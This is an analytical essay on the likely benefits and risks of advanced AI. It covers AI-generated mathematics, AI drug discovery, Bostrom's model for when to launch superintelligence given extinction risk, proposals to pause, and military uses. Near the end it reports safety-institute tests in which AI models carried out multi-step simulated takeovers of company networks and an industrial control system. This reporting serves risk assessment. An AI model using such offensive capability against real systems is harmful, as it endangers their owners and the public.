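### Research or ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who wrote Epoch AI's case for broad automation, doubt that research would be AI's most valuable use even if AI were good at it. Their evidence is the sources of past growth in the United States, where output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In official statistics, research by private firms accounts for 0.2 percentage points of that. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about the same, for a total of 0.4 points, or roughly 20% of the growth.

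About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest. Erdil and Barnett add that most of the gains from research go to people outside the firm that paid for it, so companies have less reason to use AI for research than for ordinary work that brings in revenue.

The 20% figure probably understates how much growth depends on research. When an office replaces its typewriters with computers, statisticians count the purchase as investment in equipment, even though someone had to invent the computer first. Erdil and Barnett also try an assumption more favourable to research, crediting it with all the growth that extra labour and capital can't explain. On that assumption, 1% more research spending raises output by about 0.3%, only half the effect of 1% more labour.

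That is good evidence about modest increases in research, but much weaker evidence about a ten-million-fold increase. Erdil and Barnett themselves accept that AI that automated only research would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth, enough to double a typical rich country's growth rate.

#### Whether research compounds

Research might also speed itself up. If AI can improve AI software, each generation of AI systems that do research could build a better one. Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's performance. If performance less than doubles, each improvement is smaller than the last and the process fades out.

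MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of acceleration at roughly even. Erdil and Barnett think a runaway process is unlikely, because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and chips take time to make. They would agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse if research needed only thinking. If computing power and thinking substitute for each other as poorly as capital and labour do in American manufacturing, the process would stall before software became ten times as efficient. Nobody has a good estimate of how well they substitute in AI research, so Erdil and Barnett don't rule out a runaway process.

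The cautious argument for a century of technological progress in a decade doesn't depend on this process, so MacAskill and Moorhouse could be right about technology as a whole even if Erdil and Barnett are right about AI software. The need for physical experiments is a bigger threat to the forecast.

They also disagree about whether AI will automate research before other work. Erdil and Barnett expect it to take over many ordinary jobs first, because research needs manual skill, teamwork and the ability to manage long projects. But AI research could be an exception, because its researchers are expensive and software gives them quick feedback on their mistakes.

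#### Economic value and human benefit

An invention can be worth far more to its users than it adds to output. Suppose a new drug costs $1,000 and gives a patient an extra year of healthy life. A million treatments would add about $1 billion to output, but the extra years would be worth $250 billion to the patients, at Charles Jones's figure of $250,000 for a year of an American's life.

Ordinary automation can also produce a gap like this. An AI doctor that made diagnosis nearly free and prescribed a decades-old antibiotic could save a life for a few dollars without any new research.

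Erdil and Barnett therefore have a strong case about which uses of AI will earn the most money, and a reasonable one about output unless research starts to compound. Which uses improve welfare most depends on what people lack. Someone like Nathan Rothschild, the banker who died because antibiotics had not been invented, would gain more from research, while people who can't get a treatment that already exists may gain more from automation.

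### What happened in mathematics

AI should speed up research most in mathematics, because mathematics needs almost no experiments. In 2026, AI systems began to produce many new mathematical results, and checking and understanding them became the slow part of the work.

In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* then reported ten more results on long-standing problems. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) described similar work by the company Axiom. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, said its system had sometimes solved an open problem with a complete, machine-checked proof in about 24 hours without help.

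In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The full problem is one of seven that carry a $1 million prize. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), the company said 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours. Turning the proof into computer code and checking it took another 17 hours.

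Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied it, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). The dispute bears on how much the AI contributed by itself, but not on whether the proof is correct.

#### The 722 manuscripts

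On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the results without a Lean proof.

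Being correct doesn't make a result important. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. This is one expert's opinion of about 4% of the manuscripts, and he did not choose them at random.

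OpenAI says its model failed to solve thousands of problems, but it has not published them. If the model failed on at least 2,000, it solved fewer than one in six. That would still be remarkable for open problems, especially since the average result took the equivalent of only about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. But without the failures, nobody can calculate the success rate or tell which kinds of problem AI is good at. Several mathematicians also suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself, which would make it easier to produce a long list of answers.

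#### Proving the right theorem

A Lean check shows that a proof is valid, but it can't show that the theorem is the one its authors announced. For example, Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes work did not match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

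The same difficulty arose when OpenAI announced on 26 October that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof ran to 1,147 pages, with about a million lines of Lean code. A committee of five physicists accepted it on 10 November but did not claim to understand it fully. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 25 November, explains that the first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish OpenAI's claim. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the proof.

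Peter Woit of Columbia University still thinks the announcement was misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official description of the prize problem rules out existence proofs of this type unless they also establish further properties of the theory. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote that description. Jaffe sits on the committee, and Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Their opinions support the mathematics but do not resolve Woit's objection that the result does not meet the prize's requirements.

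Witten's comments in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* support both sides of the argument about AI and research. The proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten believes ten mathematicians like him would have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the world was short of a particular kind of talent, as Amodei suspects it often is, and AI supplied it. But Witten doubts the proof will change how physicists work, because they already trusted the theory. A major result in mathematics can make little difference to people's lives, at least at first.

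#### Laboratory science

Large gains in biology show more clearly how one fast step can leave the others slow. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold system has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compare with millions of years of work by human researchers. Someone developing a cancer drug still has to find out how chemical changes in the body alter the protein's behaviour, find a compound that blocks the protein without doing too much harm, and test the compound in cells, animals and people. Drug development as a whole did not speed up in proportion to the labour AlphaFold saved.

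Mathematics also gives some support to the view that AI can transform a research field before it takes over most ordinary jobs. It is the most favourable case, though, because mathematical research rarely requires laboratory work.

### Dangerous discoveries

Faster research would also bring harmful inventions sooner. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) is particularly concerned with "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let one person or a small group do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of such a recipe today, but before physicists understood nuclear fission, nobody could have guessed that bringing together two pieces of metal, each light enough to carry, could destroy a city. Even during the Second World War, an American admiral with expertise in explosives predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

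An AI that always obeyed its users would not remove the danger, because some users might ask it for the recipe.

Nielsen offers little direct evidence that recipes for ruin exist. He finds that physicists and chemists tend to take the idea more seriously than economists do, and he admits that such intuitions depend on training. He also explains that evidence is hard to provide because if people can already describe a recipe in detail, it didn't take a superhuman intelligence to find it. That is a fair point, but it leaves his main premise almost impossible to test.

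Over the past four centuries, science has given individuals far more power to do harm, yet violence has fallen, which gives some grounds for hope. Nielsen attributes the fall partly to better institutions and more cooperation, but those institutions had decades to adjust to each new danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

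Nielsen argues for "coceleration", speeding up safety along with technical ability, rather than for stopping research. The order of inventions can matter a great deal. A virus that would devastate one population may do little harm to another already immune to it, and long-range missiles are less threatening if an effective shield exists before anyone builds them. People who control AI research labour could therefore direct it first towards vaccines, secure software and ways to detect new diseases. MacAskill and Moorhouse would add AI tools that help people make decisions and reach agreements, so that people are widely using them before the fastest changes begin.

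Steering research would be hard where the same knowledge both protects and harms. Researchers once accidentally made mousepox, a virus that infects mice, far more lethal. The mathematician John von Neumann warned in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. There might also be no defence against some inventions, and Nielsen suggests that the only protection then would be to avoid the research that leads to them.

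Protective research would also need to start early. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people before it protects a population, whereas an attacker may need to release a virus only once. Companies are unlikely to start early enough by themselves. Erdil and Barnett observe that firms already miss out on most of the gains from their research, and a firm that prevents a pandemic would find it especially hard to charge everyone it protected. Governments or charities would probably have to pay for much of the work before the danger was obvious.

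## Longer and healthier lives

Most people would notice faster research mainly through medicine. Before regulators approve a new drug, doctors test its safety on a few volunteers (phase 1), try it on a modest number of patients to see whether it seems to work (phase 2), and then try it on hundreds or thousands to test this more reliably (phase 3). AI has shortened the earlier work of finding a target, usually a protein that drives the disease, and designing a molecule to act on it, but the trials still take years.

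### How far AI-designed drugs have got

Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is an unusually good test of AI drug discovery because AI helped find both the target and the molecule. It is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. Insilico went from a target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, and to the first human trials in about 30 months. Full results from patients appeared in June 2025, more than three years after the first volunteers took the drug.

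*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients in China received either rentosertib or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could force out in one breath rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo. This is encouraging, but only 18 patients took the highest dose, the margins of error for the two groups overlapped, and some patients stopped treatment because of side effects such as liver damage. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps anyone live longer.

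Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda, has gone further. In December 2025, Takeda reported that the pill had worked better than a placebo in phase 3 trials. Its designers used software that combines physical simulation with machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable. Biologists already knew the target, and the software helped the designers find a better molecule.

Other candidates have failed. Recursion, a company that uses AI to compare images of cells, dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain in May 2025, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of benefit. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules succeeded in phase 1, well above the usual rate, but only four of ten succeeded in phase 2, about average. The samples are small, but the results suggest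 that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which protein to target.

#### Why trials might get shorter

Amodei expects clinical trials to speed up as drugs improve. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it is worth taking. If a drug cured most patients, a much smaller study would show that it worked. He points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. He allows about a year for each future drug, with many in development at once.

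The COVID vaccines were unusually quick to test because the virus was spreading so fast that enough people in the trials caught it within months to show whether the vaccines worked. A trial to find out whether a pill taken at 50 prevents Alzheimer's disease at 75 would have to run for about 25 years.

Drugs that slow ageing would have the same problem. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that would show quickly whether a drug was working. It would be reliable only if a drug couldn't improve it without also slowing ageing.

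If all this goes well, he expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He thinks this progress could prevent nearly all natural infectious disease, reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, prevent Alzheimer's, and double the human lifespan to 150. Repairing the damage in people who already have Alzheimer's might be much harder.

Past trends support some of these predictions better than others. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. Life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but Amodei acknowledges that this came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially among children. Rich countries have few child deaths left to prevent, so reaching 150 would require slowing ageing itself. As evidence that this is possible,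 he cites drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% and turtles that live for 200 years.

### Mental illness

Hundreds of millions of people live with addiction, depression, schizophrenia or another condition that can make life much worse without making it much shorter. Health economists measure such losses in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count a year at half of full health as half a year. If a condition halves somebody's quality of life for 40 years, curing it at the start is worth 20 QALYs, the same as giving a healthy person 20 more years.

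Amodei sees four ways for AI to help:

- It could find new drugs and the genes that contribute to mental illness.
- It could improve the tools that record and change the activity of individual neurons.
- It could help to explain how networks of neurons go wrong. Researchers have already found a mechanism in artificial networks that neuroscientists later found in the brains of mice.
- It could improve behavioural treatment, for instance through an AI coach that helps people to keep to it.

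He guesses that together these could cure or prevent most mental illness in five to ten years. He is less sure about psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities, where parts of the brain may have developed differently from the start. He also hopes for help with everyday troubles such as anxiety and poor concentration, and more frequent moments of joy, love and creative inspiration. In neuroscience, he worked on probes for small groups of neurons, and he says he is not an expert in psychiatric disease.

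Behavioural treatment can benefit from AI sooner than drug treatment because it doesn't need a new molecule. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. Depression symptoms among its users fell by about half on average, though a few weeks of relief is far from a cure. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the improvement may have come from attention or from expecting to get better.

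New psychiatric drugs may take longer to develop than other drugs. Many depressed patients improve on a placebo, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and no laboratory animal is a reliable substitute for a depressed person. Better brain measurements might help with both problems.

### What longer lives are worth

Charles Jones's model gave longer life far more weight than extra consumption. Historical estimates of its value are also high. In *The Health of Nations*, William Nordhaus (2002) used the value of a statistical life to measure what Americans gained from falling death rates in the twentieth century. He estimated that this gain was worth about as much as the growth in consumption of all other goods and services combined.

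In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used a model of lifetime well-being in which extra years are worth more to people who are healthy and have more to enjoy. They estimated that longer lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to American wealth between 1970 and 2000, or about half of average annual output. They valued a cure for cancer at about $50 trillion.

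These methods have two weaknesses. They take the price people put on very small risks and apply it to whole lives, and they value a year of life more highly in rich countries only because people there can pay more. We also cannot treat health and growth as separate achievements, because growing economies paid for many of the sewers, hospitals and laboratories that helped people live longer.

Andrew Scott, Martin Ellison and David Sinclair (2021) applied a similar method to the future in *The Economic Value of Targeting Aging*. They estimated that slowing ageing enough to add one year to American life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and that adding ten would be worth $367 trillion. The tenth year is worth nearly as much as the first because people who age slowly have more healthy years to look forward to.

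Curing one disease is worth less than slowing ageing, because an 85-year-old who survives cancer may soon develop heart disease or dementia. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair also found that making old age healthier is currently worth more than making it longer, so a treatment that only kept frail people alive would miss much of the benefit.

### How much risk longer lives would justify

If superintelligence could stop ageing, everyone who died while waiting for it would lose a great deal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) uses this to argue that people now alive might reasonably accept a high risk of extinction. He takes a person-affecting view, which here counts only the interests of people who already exist. Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since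 about 170,000 people die every day without it.

His simplest model assumes that superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007). Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy as long as

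(1 − x) × 1400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If ageing continued and people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 1 − 40/60, or one third. With Amodei's lifespan of 150, a 33-year-old would have 117 years left, and the break-even risk would be about 66%. Better lives also raise the break-even risk. In the 60-year case, it would rise from one third to two thirds if each year were twice as good as a year now.

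The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in a hundred got it and lived for 1,400 years, while the rest lived another 40 years as usual, average remaining life expectancy would be about 54 years. The break-even risk would be only 25%.

Most people would also want better odds than average years of life alone would suggest. Few would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. Bostrom accounts for this with a formula like Jones's, in which γ sets how fast the value of extra years falls. Health economists estimate γ at around 0.26 for years of life. In the simple model, that value lowers the break-even risk from 97% to about 93%, or from one third to about 26% if people gain only 20 years.

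### When to launch

Safety research may reduce the risk over time, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. His formula for the best delay, t, is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + ρ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of extinction from launching today, and r is how fast safety work reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and m₁ after it (1 in 1,400). The discount rate, ρ, sets how much less people care about later years. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

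The table gives some results from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 50%, future discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | 29 years |
| 5% | launch at once | 8.8 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

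Without discounting, the delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very slowly, people die during the wait for little benefit, and if it improves very fast, the safety work is soon done.

Discounting usually lengthens the delay, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries people hope to gain but hardly changes the value of the next few years. If life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the delay, since waiting postpones the better life.

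Higher quality of life after the launch shortens the delay only up to a point. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, and a 3% discount rate, making life after the launch twice as good cuts the wait from 11 years to about 7. Even if that life were infinitely good, the wait would be about three and a half years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it.

#### A pause at the end

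Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years between building the system and releasing it widely. In some, he would also speed up development to reach the period of faster safety research sooner.

He also models safety tests that more dangerous systems are more likely to fail. These tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. With such tests, it is better to decide in advance how to respond to the results than to fix a launch date. This only helps if the people in charge are willing to wait when a system fails.

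#### The death rate

Bostrom's model makes short delays look more harmful than they are. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. But 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a delay of a few years.

If safety work reduces the risk by 10% a year and nobody discounts the future, Bostrom's formula favours an immediate launch whenever the risk is below about 19%. Using the actual death rate lowers that threshold to about 6%, above which some delay is worthwhile. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so this correction matters most for short delays.

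### Objections to Bostrom's model

The mathematician Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose interests were central to much of Bostrom's earlier work. Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, so its implications are worth knowing.

Even a little concern for future people would change the result. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, with no discounting, people now alive would do best to launch after 9.4 years, when the risk is still 19%. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely, they could wait almost 20 years, when the risk would be about 6%.

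Häggström also argues that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, but it is a reasonable challenge to a model built without asking people what they want. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

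Bostrom considers people's love for one another. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so he expects these preferences to roughly cancel out. This reasoning covers only people now alive and leaves out other things people may value, such as living in a world they understand.

He accepts that the best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, who can wait longer. Giving extra weight to the worst off would usually make the best date earlier.

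Some people feel that about 70 years is a full life, which would favour a later date for superintelligence. Bostrom answers that old age may seem worth less because it now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might change. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

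#### Longer life without superintelligence

DaystarEld, a commenter on LessWrong, points out that Bostrom pays little attention to other ways of extending life. Bostrom does write that an effective treatment for ageing could justify a much longer wait. If the rate of age-related decline fell by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would expose people to no more risk of death than a delay of under ten years does now. But he never estimates how likely such a treatment is, though he models safety progress in great detail.

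Bostrom has replied that longevity research has made slow progress, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason to pause late. DaystarEld's objection still has force, because the medical advances Amodei forecasts do not obviously require a system far beyond human ability. If a less powerful and safer AI could provide most of the extra years of life, taking the added risk of superintelligence would bring much less benefit.

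#### What the 97% figure means

In Bostrom's simple model, average life expectancy would be the same with or without superintelligence if superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing everyone. The model ignores fairness and people's dislike of gambling with their lives, and Bostrom has said that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He also writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could drive research into secret or military projects.

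Häggström is not satisfied by such disclaimers. He worries that policymakers will remember the argument for speed and forget the assumptions.

Another objection starts from a footnote where Bostrom lets the risk stand for the share of humanity that would die. On that reading, the simple model implies that it would be worth killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find this monstrous, yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replies that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a dangerous technology to develop, even if the expected deaths are equal, and that the outcomes would be extremely unequal. Both replies rely on moral considerations that average life expectancy doesn't capture.

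### The health cost of a slower pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, even though he still believed AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He knows the harm delay can do, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Amodei has a short delay in mind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* quotes him as saying that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time well. He does not want companies to stop training models altogether.

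A two-year delay could cause at most about 124 million deaths, the number of people who die in two years at the current rate. The actual number would be lower because no treatment would prevent every death and researchers could go on using existing AI in the meantime. Even if superintelligence would give everyone 1,400 years of life, a two-year delay would be worthwhile for people now alive if it reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to about 8.5%. With Bostrom's higher death rate, the delay would have to reduce the risk to below 6%. Amodei's proposal can therefore be worthwhile even when judged only by the life expectancy of people now alive, provided the extra time makes AI safer.

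In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and restrain their systems, rather than being fixed. In Bostrom's terms, developers partly choose how fast the risk falls. A two-year delay might therefore be worthwhile if developers used it for careful work, even if it would not be worthwhile were they to do nothing.

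Anthropic's first commitment was much smaller. Häggström (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the company will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. Häggström finds this absurdly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would total only 84 days. They should also do patients very little harm, because Anthropic could still use each new model for medical research in the meantime.

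## Military advantage and protection from attack

A government that slows AI development to make it safer has to consider what its rivals will do in the meantime. If the dominance camp is right about superintelligence, a country that comes second might lose its independence. Protection from attack is also a benefit in itself, and it may matter more than any rise in income to people who live beside an aggressive power.

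### Five ways AI could strengthen armed forces

AI could improve intelligence and planning, cyber operations, weapons research, autonomous forces and industrial output. How soon a lead in AI would matter in each area depends mostly on how much new equipment that area needs.

Even a small lead in AI could matter for military intelligence before the economy had grown at all. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed AI and nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy said the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search that data for a missile truck hidden under a bridge.

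Planning is harder to improve, as the political scientist James Fearon explains in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers published by the research organisation RAND. A general could choose between two lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the result. There are also no past wars of the same kind against which to check an AI's forecast of a war between the United States and China.

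Cyber operations could benefit just as early, because a program that breaks into one computer can attack thousands more with almost no extra effort. The advantage might not last, since the other side can fix the weakness the program exploited once it notices the attack.

A small lead in weapons research would usually take time to matter. AI might design a better missile in a day, but people would still have to build it, test it and train crews to use it. The exceptions are weapons that need little manufacturing, such as a new virus.

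Drones are cheap, and Fearon observes that early use of them helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russia. A small lead in autonomous forces could therefore decide a local war without a surge in economic growth. But holding a large country would take far more machines, and factories to replace the ones lost.

Industrial output is the slowest source of military advantage, because it is a form of economic growth. A country whose robots built more robot factories could eventually outproduce everyone else in drones and missiles, but a lead of a few months would make little difference until it had built the factories.

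### What the cyber tests measured

The best evidence so far about AI's military abilities concerns cyber operations. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested whether AI models could complete a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. In the early tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

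The newer Mythos Preview also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts are too few for the exact rates to mean much, but progress has been fast. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks.

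The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI told the models to attack and gave them access to the network. It notes that nobody was defending the network, that the network lacked common security tools, and that the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

In a war, the attacker would also know much less about its target, a secret military network that might be partly disconnected from the internet. The attacker might have to stay hidden inside the network for months and then strike at the same moment as its missiles. Success in six attempts out of ten would suit a criminal, who can try another company after a failure, but would be much less useful to a general, whose failed attack could warn the enemy that war was about to begin. Even a successful attack might disable equipment for only a few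 days.

### The argument for a decisive advantage

Bostrom popularized the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He reasoned that a single winner is more likely if AI improves quickly relative to the gap between the leader and its rivals. If AI went from human ability to far beyond it within days, the leading project would probably finish before anyone else had started. If the change took decades, several projects would probably reach each stage at about the same time.

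Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the military case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, about as many soldiers and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to prepare its defences, but the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours.

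| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks lost | 31 | more than 3,000 |

Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, sensors and stealth. If AI fits a century of military progress into a decade, a country two or three years ahead would have a lead as large as the coalition's. He thinks even a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking them.

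But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its crews, whereas a lead in AI begins as a lead in designs. If a new aircraft takes eight years to bring into service, a country two years ahead in research may have to fight with aircraft no better than its rival's. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition's victory was limited, since it drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power.

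Aschenbrenner wants democracies to lead in AI mainly to keep dictatorships from taking the lead. He fears that a dictator with superintelligence could conquer other countries and never lose power at home. He also thinks a lead would make AI safer, because an alliance that was two years ahead could pause for six months to check its systems, while an alliance that was only two months ahead could not.

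On this view, the main military benefit of AI is avoiding a disaster, so the value of that benefit depends on how likely the disaster is. If no country can gain a decisive advantage, racing for one adds danger and gains little. Miles Brundage, who also wrote for the RAND collection, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety.

### Nuclear retaliation

Fearon doubts that AI will let one country dominate the rest, mainly because several countries have nuclear weapons. A country has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

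Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins, and a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. AI could therefore make a country immensely rich without letting it conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

To remove this protection, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down the missiles after launch. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with all of these but see serious obstacles:

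- Submarines. Seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from many sensors, but the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles, and the other side can play recordings of submarines to confuse the search.
- Mobile launchers. Russia and China carry some missiles on trucks. AI could narrow down where the trucks might be, but crews can hide them under netting, build decoys or simply drive faster.
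- Orders to fire. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the government.
- Missile defence. Interceptors would have less than 30 minutes to stop hundreds of missiles and tell them apart from decoys. A system that might cope with North Korea's long-range missiles, though not Russia's, could cost the United States about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

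The attacker would also need near-perfect results. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker would destroy all 110 about one time in three. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

In reality the chances would not be independent. Better sensors might expose every submarine, or one software fault might cause the attacker to miss them all. The attacker could not find out beforehand which would happen, because nobody can rehearse a surprise attack on another country's real submarines.

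#### Whether AI could make a first strike affordable

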